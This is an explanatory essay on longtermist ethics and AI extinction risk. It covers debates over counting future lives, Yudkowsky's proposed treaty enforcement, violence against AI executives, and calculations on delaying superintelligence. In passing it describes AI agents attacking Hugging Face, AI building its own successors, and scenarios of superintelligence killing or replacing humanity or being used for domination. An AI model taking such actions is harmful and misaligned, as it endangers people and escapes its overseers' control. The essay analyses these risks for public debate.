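The number of future lives depends mostly on how long humanity survives. Bostrom mentions that the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. If the risk never fell below that, humanity would last for 1,000 years on average, and a billion people at a time would produce 10 billion lives rather than 10¹⁶. Preventing extinction this year would then be worth a million times less. Bostrom expects the danger to fall sharply once people have settled many planets and have few dangerous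 technologies left to discover. The argument therefore works best if the present is unusually dangerous and the next billion years are unusually safe, which could be true but which nobody can check.

Many listeners would object earlier in the argument, to the claim that possible people count. A child who is never conceived does not exist to be deprived of life. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that, on a person-affecting view, which leaves out merely possible people, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive. He put this loss "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, preventing extinction would be very important but would not automatically outrank everything else.

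Supporters of the impersonal view can point to the woman who should wait a few months and have a healthier child. Her case suggests that it matters which people come to exist, but it doesn't show that every additional happy person makes the world better, which Bostrom's argument requires. Avital Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* offers a more direct example, in which everyone on Earth discovers that they are sterile. Balwit thinks that, apart from the grief of people who wanted children, it would be tragic for nobody to be left to laugh at a joke or listen to music. Many people would agree, though it is hard to forget about the last generation growing old with nobody to look after them.

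Both sides can care about future generations. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, argues that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. Someone with a person-affecting view can agree that it is wrong to bury waste that will poison people in the year 3000. The two sides disagree about whether it would be a loss if nobody were alive then.

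Even if possible people count, ten trillion happy planets may not be ten trillion times as good as one. Perhaps humanity is valuable partly for its variety, and each extra planet adds a little less value than the one before. Bostrom replied that the conclusion holds as long as some significant part of what is valuable keeps adding up. A critic who thinks that every kind of value has a limit can still call extinction a terrible loss without letting it outweigh all other concerns.

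Bostrom also thought the argument would still hold if lives in the distant future were discounted somewhat, but the discount has to be small. If lives count for 1 percent less each year, an endless future is worth only about as much as a hundred years at full value. Economists routinely discount money like this, but discounting lives has strange results, such as one death today outweighing about 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

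Tiny probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose a stranger promises to create 10³⁰ happy lives in exchange for your savings. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if there is one chance in 10²⁰ that the promise is true, paying has an expected value of ten billion lives. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it implies that you should pay. Bostrom admitted in a 2013 footnote that extremely small chances raise unresolved issues, and Balwit notes that Bostrom was one of the first longtermists to warn against simply following expected value.

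Defenders can reply that the risk itself isn't tiny. Bostrom described 10 to 20 percent this century as a typical estimate among those who had studied existential risk. But one donor or campaigner might change that figure by only a tiny amount. A better reply is that ignoring small chances can also be a mistake. If a million people could each reduce a danger by one in a million, but each decided that was too small to matter, they would leave in place a danger they could have removed together. This reasoning makes sense when people understand how their efforts add up, but it doesn't justify trusting a made-up probability of one in 10²⁰.

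The argument multiplies a small change in extinction risk by the number of future lives, so a campaign that slightly raised the risk would count as one of the worst things anyone has ever done. Bostrom warned that governments could use speculative fears to justify aggression or repression, and that clumsy efforts to reduce existential risk might increase it overall. Balwit gives some plausible examples of useful work, such as detecting new pathogens early and developing vaccines faster. In AI, however, people who fear the same catastrophe disagree about whether to ban the research or help the more careful companies stay ahead, so at least one side is wrong about how to prevent it.

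### How the argument became a public controversy

For years these objections interested mainly philosophers and members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of helping others that do the most good. Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had written a book defending the general idea, presented the argument to a wider audience as a scandal. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), published in Current Affairs, Torres called longtermism "an immensely dangerous ideology". Torres published a second essay in the magazine *Aeon* that autumn. Readers of the website MetaFilter discussed that essay under the title *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021), which came from a sentence Bostrom had written for a small journal 19 years earlier.

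Torres's main complaint was that present suffering hardly matters if future lives count for so much. The essay in Current Affairs describes two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that raises the chance that 10¹⁴ people will exist in the future by one millionth of one percentage point. Using figures from a 2021 paper by Greaves and MacAskill, Torres concluded that longtermists would have to flip a coin, and hoped that readers would not. The arithmetic is correct, since the second button also adds a million lives in expectation. Anyone who accepts the premises therefore has to explain why it would be wrong to choose by coin flip.

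Some of the quotations are less fair. Torres quoted Bostrom as writing that "priority number one, two, three, and four" should be to reduce existential risk. Balwit pointed out that the original sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and said that Bostrom isn't one. Bostrom was describing what utilitarianism implies. The omission is serious, but his own position isn't modest. In 2013 he recommended making existential risk "a dominant consideration whenever we act out of an impersonal concern for humankind".

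Torres also quoted a line from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which describes a collapse of civilisation that some people survive as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres left out the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggested that perhaps we should view both this and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes". In a passage about global warming from the same paper, Bostrom expected economic growth to far exceed the economic cost of warming, which the Stern Review had put at 5 to 20 percent of consumption per person. He was comparing economic gains with economic losses, and the passage loses some of that meaning because Torres set it beside heatwaves and the displacement of millions of people.

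The full context doesn't always help Bostrom. Torres quoted the "mere ripples" sentence from 2002 fairly accurately, but added the Holocaust to the disasters it described. Bostrom had named the Second World War but not the Holocaust, though in 2013 he included the Holocaust among events that "fail to register" on a graph of world population. Torres omitted the sentence after "mere ripples", in which Bostrom wrote that such catastrophes had not "significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness". That claim is harsher than the famous phrase and much harder to defend.

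Torres was also right about Greaves and MacAskill's remark, in a 2019 working paper, about ignoring an action's effects over the next 100 or even 1,000 years. Balwit objected that they were working through particular moral assumptions. But in the paper's abstract, which *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism”* reproduces, they wrote that "we can often simply ignore shorter-run effects" and described their case as robust to changes in those assumptions.

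The most controversial passage came from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation, which said that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate more and are more productive. Torres associated this with white supremacy. Balwit replied that Beckstead valued all lives equally in themselves and had given thousands of dollars to fight global poverty as a graduate student earning about $20,000 a year. She added that other things are not equal, since donations go further in poor countries. Her reply defends Beckstead's character well but is a weaker defence of his argument, which implies that people with less influence over the future are less important to save.

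Torres went furthest in claiming that, by Bostrom's reasoning, it is obviously right to sacrifice billions of living people for a tiny reduction in risk. Bostrom had compared the value of reducing the risk with the value of saving a billion lives, but had not discussed killing anyone. Most people see a great difference between failing to save someone and killing them, but a simple utilitarian sees much less, so critics can fairly ask what would rule out killing. Balwit answered that longtermists hold many different moral views, take their own uncertainty seriously, and publish warnings against doing harm for a good cause. Torres replied in *A Harmful Idea* by reprinting Balwit's whole essay with objections inserted, and noted that Balwit worked at the institute Bostrom ran.

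Balwit also complained that Torres treated academic thought experiments as practical advice. That complaint is weaker because people had acted on the thought experiments. By Balwit's own account, longtermist causes were receiving about $200 million a year, and sympathetic philanthropists had committed about $20 billion. She argued that donors were only deciding where extra money would do the most good. Climate change already received billions of dollars a year from philanthropists, whereas nuclear security had no major funder.

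One of those donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His FTX Future Fund supported projects "to improve humanity's long-term prospects". In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Each round raises expected value by 2 percent, but the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is about one in 800. That November, FTX collapsed with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud.

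The fraud hurt the defenders badly, although it has no bearing on whether future people count, and greed or recklessness alone could explain it. Balwit had written that longtermists seemed "unusually careful not to cause harm", and now one of their most famous supporters had harmed a very large number of people. The movement's published warnings against such conduct had not prevented it.

In Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), the interviewer asked Torres to begin with a fair pitch for effective altruism. Torres started with Peter Singer's story of a passer-by who can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond only by ruining a new suit. The story appeals to almost everyone. The argument from future lives seems to imply that the passer-by should walk on if the time could be better spent on existential risk, so it isn't surprising that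 people who liked the story feel betrayed. Singer himself, whose writing helped inspire the movement, objected when Bostrom warned against frittering away altruism on "feel-good projects", calling this "harsh language" to use about helping the poor.

### If machines inherit the future

Critics in 2021 mostly worried that longtermists would neglect the living. By 2026 some of them feared that utilitarians at AI companies would let everyone die. This fear comes from a weakness in the argument when applied to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nothing behind, but a superintelligence that killed everyone might settle the galaxy. If it were conscious and happy, or created other minds that were, the future could contain as much well-being as Bostrom hoped for. Someone who only wants to maximise total well-being would then have no obvious reason to prefer humans, or to delay AI for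 their sake.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers all intelligent life from Earth, which could include AI successors, and he saw no reason to think that what we value depends on belonging to one biological species. But he also described a rich, technologically advanced future in which machines without consciousness have replaced people, leaving nobody to enjoy it. A superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips might create such a future. Since nobody knows whether AI successors would be conscious or happy, a utilitarian can't assume either that they would be worse than humans or that they would be as good.

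Bostrom's figures, however, give a utilitarian little reason to gamble. Waiting a million years to find out would use up 0.1 percent of a billion-year future. Handing the future over too early could lose all of it, and nobody could reverse the decision.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that some utilitarians might take the gamble anyway. The forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* attributes the essay to Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on extinction, so the accusation came from someone who shares the fear of AI. In the essay's scenario, the public votes to keep humans in control, but a utilitarian employee releases AI systems, believing that they would create far more happiness and knowing that people might die out as a result. The essay also describes a proposal by Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman in which AIs with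 an exceptional capacity for well-being get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get the rest.

If only total well-being counts and machines can produce more of it, it follows that humans have no special claim to anything. The evidence that real people accept this conclusion is much weaker. Hendrycks cites guesses by one researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10 percent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and another 5 percent because it will be fitter to survive. Much of the remaining evidence is that jobs, marriages and a shared house connect AI companies to effective altruism. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people involved would endorse human extinction.

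The best-known remarks in favour of replacing humanity didn't come from utilitarians. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called superintelligence "just the next step in evolution" and dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the methods used to train AI, said that "we should not resist succession". Hendrycks classes both as accelerationists, who value intelligence and evolutionary fitness more than happiness. The public has little reason to care whether such remarks come from accelerationists or utilitarians. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he mentioned evolution rather than utilitarianism, and named money and competition as motives too.

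Hendrycks recommends weighing other people's well-being by how closely they are connected to us. This would protect humanity from being replaced by machines and fits how parents feel about their children, but it might also excuse caring less about foreigners.

### The danger to people now alive

Seven months before FTX collapsed, Alexander had suggested avoiding most of this dispute. In *“Long-termism” vs. “existential risk”* (2022), a post for effective altruists, he complained that they often introduced AI risk by asking people to value their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves, when it would be simpler to say that AI might "kill you and everyone you know". He cited researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. He thought philosophers motivated by the far future should say so, but everyone else could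 go straight to the most important question, whether people were likely to die soon.

That August the journalist Matt Yglesias made a similar point in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, arguing that existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas". Herd (2024), in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, went further and claimed that most people barely care about possibilities even 20 years away. Sceptics who discussed the subject with Herd often began by denying that a general AI would kill anyone, but it later emerged that they didn't expect one in their lifetimes and so had little interest in what it might do. Herd advises discussing timing first, pleasantly, and pointing out that many experts expect such AI fairly soon. Herd's evidence comes from conversations rather than a survey, but it is consistent with Field's study, in which a large share of sceptics thought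 superintelligence was far away.

A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people has an expected cost of 80 million lives, about as many people as live in Germany. Nobody needs to multiply by the number of stars to find that alarming. Counting future lives makes a much bigger difference when the change in risk is small:

| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Lives saved on average, counting people now alive | Lives saved on average, counting 10¹⁶ future lives |
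|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| One millionth of one percentage point | 80 | 100 million |

Alexander thought that the two approaches rarely lead to different decisions. He calculated that a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk would save about 7,000 living people on average, and that good charities could save as many for $30 million. Spending $30 million on preventing extinction would probably achieve a larger reduction, so both approaches would justify it. But the approaches agree only while there are cheap ways to reduce the risk. At the same price per life, someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives should be willing to pay over $40 trillion for a one-in-a-million reduction.

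They also disagree about sacrifice. In an example quoted in *More Longtermism* (2022), Yglesias supposed that killing half of humanity would reduce a risk of extinction from 0.001 to 0.0001 percent. If only living people count, this kills four billion people to save an average of 72,000. If 10¹⁶ future lives count too, it saves an average of 90 billion, and only a separate rule against killing would forbid it. They would also disagree about a case that involves no killing, such as a shelter that kept 10,000 people alive through a global catastrophe. Someone who counts only living people would value the shelter at 10,000 lives, while Parfit might also count all the future lives that depend on those survivors.

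In a reply to Alexander's post, MacAskill called the practical agreement "very fragile". People who join only because they fear for their own lives might leave if progress in AI slowed. They might also ignore a future in which AI obeys its makers but locks in bad values. And if they came to think the risk was small, they might want superintelligence sooner, because it could give them long and healthy lives.

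Counting only living people has one clear advantage with the public, because replacing humanity with happier machines never counts as a success. Its implications for delay are less comfortable, since people alive today could miss the benefits of advanced technology altogether if it were delayed by even 50 years, whereas waiting another thousand years would sacrifice almost nothing if future lives count as well. Bostrom noticed in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives, and he returned to the problem in 2026.

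## Arguments that accept deaths now for a safer future

People who want to prevent extinction eventually have to say what they would sacrifice to do so, and that may include other people's lives. Some argue that governments should risk a war to stop dangerous AI. Others would delay AI even if patients died in the meantime of diseases it could have cured. In 2026 Bostrom explored the opposite trade, accepting some risk that AI will kill everyone in order to get the cures sooner. Although he favoured speed over caution, critics objected in much the same way, because he too was making calculations about lives he had no right to risk.

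### Risking war to stop dangerous AI

Yudkowsky didn't sign the open letter of March 2023, whose signatories asked for a six-month pause, because he thought it understated the danger. In *TIME* on 29 March, he proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every new GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as methods improved.

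Two passages about enforcement drew most of the anger. According to the first, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster. According to the second, they should say openly that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

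Many readers took this as a call for nuclear war. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". It added that neither the United States nor China would tolerate an airstrike on its territory, and that he was therefore willing to kill potentially billions of people.

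Yudkowsky clarified on 31 March that he meant an alliance should destroy the data center with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened to use its nuclear weapons. He was willing to risk the other side starting a nuclear exchange, but he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He conceded that attacking a country that had never signed the agreement would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent. He also thought that announcing the policy in advance would make war less likely, because no country would build the data center thinking the alliance was bluffing.

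Vice was wrong about the threat, which does not appear in the article. It had a stronger case about the danger, because who fires first matters little to the people under the missiles, even though it matters a great deal for blame.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends mostly on how likely extinction is. If bombing a data center carried a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that killed five billion people, it would kill 250 million people on average. Counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive, the strike would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than three percentage points to be worthwhile. Yudkowsky would consider that threshold easy to meet. Someone who thinks the data center has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would expect the strike to kill about three times as many people as it saved. Most readers of *TIME* had never heard Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking extinction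 so likely, and a short article could not explain much of his reasoning.

The article made its case through people who are already alive. It describes a little girl called Nina who had just lost a tooth and might not live to grow up. Yudkowsky wrote very differently on Twitter when someone asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a human mind can. He answered that there should be enough survivors for "a viable reproductive population", with room to spare and a sustainable food supply. Humanity would then still have "a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the reply because he worried that people would see it as support for a nuclear first strike.

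The reply accepted a much greater loss of life than the article had, though it didn't recommend a first strike. Its condition could be met even if only a small fraction of humanity survived. The reply also changed the reason for preventing extinction, because the possibility of reaching the stars matters greatly only if the people who might one day live there count too, as they do in Bostrom's 2003 argument.

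### Why a comparison sounds like a recommendation

The AI researcher Richard Ngo offered an explanation of such misunderstandings in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (1 April 2023). He distinguished decoupling norms, under which listeners judge a claim on its own, from contextualising norms, under which the speaker also answers for what the claim implies or suggests. His example is the claim that, other things being equal, a child's accidental death is worse than the murder of an old person. Moral philosophers would hear only a comparison of two outcomes, but in a policy debate the same claim might sound like partial support for killing old people to protect children from accidents.

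Most people would agree that human extinction is worse than a nuclear war that leaves survivors. But in *TIME* the comparison appeared next to a proposal for airstrikes, and readers understandably took it as part of the proposal.

Ngo listed several reasons someone could agree with the comparison and still refuse to start a war. They might have a firm rule against starting wars, or worry that supporting one would make others more likely. They might hold power only because people trusted them not to use it that way. And if many people disagreed with them about the danger, acting alone would set a bad example for everyone else who felt equally certain. Philosophers can leave these reservations unstated when they talk to each other, but the public has no reason to assume them.

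The public has some grounds for suspicion. Ngo pointed out that people can spread stereotypes with literally true statements about unusual cases. They can also use hypothetical questions to put opponents on the defensive, then insist that they were only asking.

Ngo's readers argued about whether better wording would have helped. One thought that many people cannot keep a sentence with several parts in mind, so they replace it with a simpler and crazier one. On this view, the article needed a short lesson on deterrence. Another called "run some risk" needlessly vague and said that five minutes of thought would have been enough to identify the nuclear sentences as the most likely to cause trouble. The second reader seems to be right about this article, since Yudkowsky explained what he meant in a few sentences two days later.

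Better wording would not have ended the dispute, because some readers understood the proposal and thought it was far too dangerous. Ngo's explanation also works less well for the deleted reply. Yudkowsky was answering a question about how many people could be allowed to die, which was already a question about what would be permissible.

### Whether the stakes license violence

Critics have long argued that people who warn about extinction would use violence to stop an AI company if they really believed it was about to kill everyone. Since these people don't use violence, the critics say, they must be insincere, and if they convince others, somebody will eventually get hurt.

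Yudkowsky answers that a law differs from an attack. In a note of 30 March 2023, he admitted that laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and said that honest advocates should acknowledge this downside. But he thought that calling support for a treaty "violence" misused the word, and warned that doing so might even encourage terrorism. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he described lawful force as "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A company that knows the law can obey it, which makes force unnecessary.

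Most people accept the distinction between law enforcement and private violence in other cases. Someone can want the police to close an illegal laboratory without wanting the neighbours to burn it down. Private violence would also be useless against the danger from AI, because several companies in more than one country are building advanced systems and an attack on one executive would stop none of them. Such an attack would probably also make a treaty harder to negotiate.

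This practical argument doesn't rule out violence in cases where violence would work. Yudkowsky didn't claim that lawful force is always right or that unlawful force is always wrong. He said that one could make a case for John Brown, who led an armed raid against American slavery. A better reason for restraint is that people who feel certain of a catastrophe are often mistaken, and nobody would be safe if each of them acted on that certainty. Legality isn't a complete safeguard either, since governments forcibly sterilised millions of people out of fear of overpopulation.

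The question became less hypothetical on 10 April 2026, when someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a Molotov cocktail. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a second attack, with gunfire, followed within three days. The authorities said that hatred of AI had motivated the first. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that he had joined the campaign group's public chat server about two years earlier. He had posted 34 messages there. Fortune (2026) reported that none explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI said one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

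PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) reported in July that violent threats against AI companies were rising and had begun to lead to real incidents.

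Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed anti-AI groups for years, told Fortune (2026) that when people like Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, "it should not be surprising" if someone turns to extreme acts. She acknowledged that the leading PauseAI campaigner she was criticising had never advocated violence.

The evidence for a causal link is thin. The case had not come to trial by July, when a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the suspect's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Nearly everyone who hears these warnings harms nobody. Still, anyone who tells millions of people that a few companies are about to kill their children should expect some of the audience to be unstable. That is a good reason to condemn violence often, before an attack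 as well as after one, but not a good reason to hide a danger that the speaker sincerely believes in.

### What a delay costs

People can support a pause on AI development without supporting bombing, but a pause may also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, each year of delay would result in 62 million deaths.

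A delay could still save more lives than it costs if researchers used it to make AI safer. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves an average of 82 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive:

0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million lives

82 million ÷ 62 million per year ≈ 1.3 years, or about 16 months

One percentage point of safety is therefore worth a delay of about 16 months. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, the same percentage point is worth a delay of about 10 million years. The second delay is more than seven million times as long, although both calculations use the same estimate of the risk.

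The sum also shows how much safer a delay of any given length has to make AI, if only present lives count:

| Length of delay | Deaths that AI might have prevented | Reduction in extinction risk needed to make up for them |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 31 million | 0.4 percentage points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.8 percentage points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 8 percentage points |
| 30 years | 1.9 billion | 23 percentage points |

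Counting only present lives, a reduction in risk of less than half a percentage point would have been enough to justify the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, and a delay that long would have to reduce the risk by 23 percentage points. Someone who thinks extinction is almost certain can easily justify this, because the delay could reduce the risk by far more than that, but someone who puts the risk at 10 percent cannot, because even eliminating the danger would not save enough present lives.

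Delay would probably cause fewer deaths than the table shows. No technology would end all deaths on the day it arrived, because new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach poor countries. If AI prevented only half of all deaths, a reduction in risk of one percentage point would justify a delay of 32 months rather than 16. Some of the cures might also come from less dangerous systems. Yudkowsky said he might allow an exception to the ban for AI trained only on biology problems, although he would drop the exception if it complicated the ban.

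But the calculation also depends on people using the time to make AI safer. If AI is just as dangerous after the delay, the delay will have caused deaths without preventing any.

### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, took the argument about the harm of delay much further. He compared the decision to build superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The surgery could kill the patient today, but without it the disease will kill them fairly soon. He thought this was a better comparison than Russian roulette, which others had used, because someone who refuses to play roulette can go home in good health. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" would be equally true.

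His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when:

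(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

1 − *x* > 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 0.03

*x* < 0.97

Launching therefore looks worthwhile at any risk below about 97 percent. At a risk of 90 percent, life expectancy would be 140 years, more than three times what it is now. That figure is an average of two outcomes: a 90 percent chance that everyone dies at once and a 10 percent chance of living for many centuries.

The threshold is high mainly because 1,400 years is so long. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if life also became twice as good. Even 33 percent is higher than the 5, 15 or 30 percent that Alexander attributed to most people in AI safety. Under this model, many people who fear AI should prefer launching it immediately to giving it up forever.

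Bostrom's later models include the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait is a little over nine years, when the risk would be about 19 percent. Waiting another year would reduce it by about two percentage points. But about 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the gain would no longer exceed the loss. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls at the same rate, the optimal wait is only about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent but falls by only a hundredth each year, launching at once is optimal because waiting reduces the risk so little.

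A 19 percent chance of killing everyone is higher than the one-in-six chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette. The risk is acceptable under the formula because everyone in the model would otherwise die of other causes.

In Bostrom's models, people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Bostrom also recognised that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so he tried a version in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. The adjustment he chose would lower the threshold in the simplest model only from 97 to about 93 percent.

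Bostrom's most detailed models include a period before anyone can build AGI, followed by a possible pause before launch. Researchers learn the most once they have the actual system to study, so a few months or years of delay at that point improve safety more than the same delay earlier. The length of the pause could then depend on safety tests, with a quick launch if the system keeps passing and a longer wait if it fails. Bostrom summarised this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing dramatically, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people would still be alive to benefit from AGI.

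Bostrom wrote that none of this implied support for any particular policy. He listed many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, move the work to armies or reckless countries, or become a permanent ban. He also wrote, before the attacks on Altman's home, that campaigning for a pause might radicalise people.

### Objections and replies

Surgery patients consent to their operations, which the comparison leaves out. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who has long admired Bostrom's work, complained in his response, *Full speed ahead!*, that the paper "says not a word about consent". He accepted that getting permission from everyone on Earth would be impossible, but thought that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He expected people to reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live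 to 1,000. Häggström is 58, old enough that he should want an earlier launch according to Bostrom's reasoning.

Bostrom can reply that he was calculating what would be good for people, not what others are permitted to do to them. Doctors make the same distinction when they accept that an operation can be in a patient's interest and still be wrong to perform without consent. But readers need to answer both questions to decide whether companies should launch superintelligence.

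A second dispute is about who would benefit. Bostrom argued that old, sick and poor people should want superintelligence sooner because they have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight would shorten the delay. This is uncomfortable for healthy, prosperous people who want a long pause. But the argument only works if the benefits reach the old, sick and poor. Bostrom did not examine how the gains would be divided between countries, or between the developers and everyone else. Someone with only a one-in-ten chance of getting the treatment would have a risk threshold of about 77 percent. For someone who would never get it, and whose life would not otherwise improve, any risk would be a loss.

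Other critics rejected Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence would either kill everyone or make everyone healthy. They argued that its owners could use it to dominate everyone else for centuries, and that a very long life under such people might be worse than death. Bostrom's calculation assigns no probability to this outcome.

Many parents would also object on behalf of their children. Bostrom replied that concern for family roughly cancels out, because people want their children to have long lives but also want to save their ageing parents. In the simplest model, a child with 70 years left also gains on average as long as the risk of death is below 95 percent. That probably wouldn't reassure many parents. Even if the calculation is correct, they don't want anyone to take a risk that high with their child's life, however large the benefit.

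The most fundamental objection to the model is that people want humanity to survive. Under the model, nothing would be lost if everyone now alive had a long, pleasant life and nobody was ever born again. That outcome is much like the worldwide sterility that Balwit called tragic. One critic thought a calculation that ignored future people was about as useful as one made for a sociopath willing to kill anyone in their way.

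Bostrom answered several of these critics online. He agreed that people have such preferences, and said he wouldn't claim that counting only existing people was the correct view or the one he would endorse overall. He added that it might be one part of a more complicated morality, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a single view. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to serving all possible future people equally, and that his earlier papers had mostly taken the latter approach.

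This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy. It also explains how Bostrom could appear to reverse his 2003 position without becoming any less worried about AI, since he had changed whose lives he was counting. But Häggström feared that Bostrom could make bold statements in favour of speed and then retreat to "it was only a calculation" when someone objected. The restriction to "existing people" is in the title and explained in the introduction, but most readers will forget it and remember the conclusion's comparison of superintelligence to surgery for a fatal condition. Ngo's warning about comparisons applies here as much as it did to Yudkowsky's article. Policymakers who read that an extremely high risk is "worth accepting" will take it as advice.

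Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew similar protests, even though Bostrom accepted enormous risks to get superintelligence and Yudkowsky accepted them to prevent it. Each had named a level of death he could tolerate, and neither had consulted the people who might die. Psychologists have studied why such calculations make people distrust a speaker.

### Weighing cures against caution without a number

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has discussed the same trade-off without saying how many deaths would be acceptable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) began with his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and he himself had survived a cancer that would have been untreatable half a century ago. But he argued that companies must slow down,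 because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and he feared that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage.

Amodei believed that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If AI would otherwise have prevented all deaths, a two-year delay would lead to 124 million deaths, and it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. His proposal would probably lead to fewer deaths than that, because he wanted to slow progress rather than stop it. Anyone who agrees with him that the extra time would "greatly" reduce a serious risk should find the delay worthwhile, even if they count only people now alive.

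Amodei acknowledged the harm delay can do by talking about his father's death, without multiplying that loss by 62 million. Readers can understand that he wants cures quickly and still thinks the industry is moving too fast. His story is easier to hear than a table of deaths, but readers can't use it to check whether a one-year delay would be enough or a ten-year delay too long.

In the November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he thought the risk from AI depended on how carefully companies and governments behaved. He disliked the common view of building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He proposed legislation requiring testing, outside evaluators and limits on how fast AI could improve itself. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced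 AI first.

His objection to the dice is a good reply to Bostrom's simplest model, in which the risk never changes, but it is weaker against the later models, in which safety research steadily reduces the risk. Amodei and Bostrom agree about a good deal. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because AI models were too weak to teach researchers much, but that slowing down is valuable now that researchers can study more capable ones. Bostrom likewise recommended saving the delay for the final stage.

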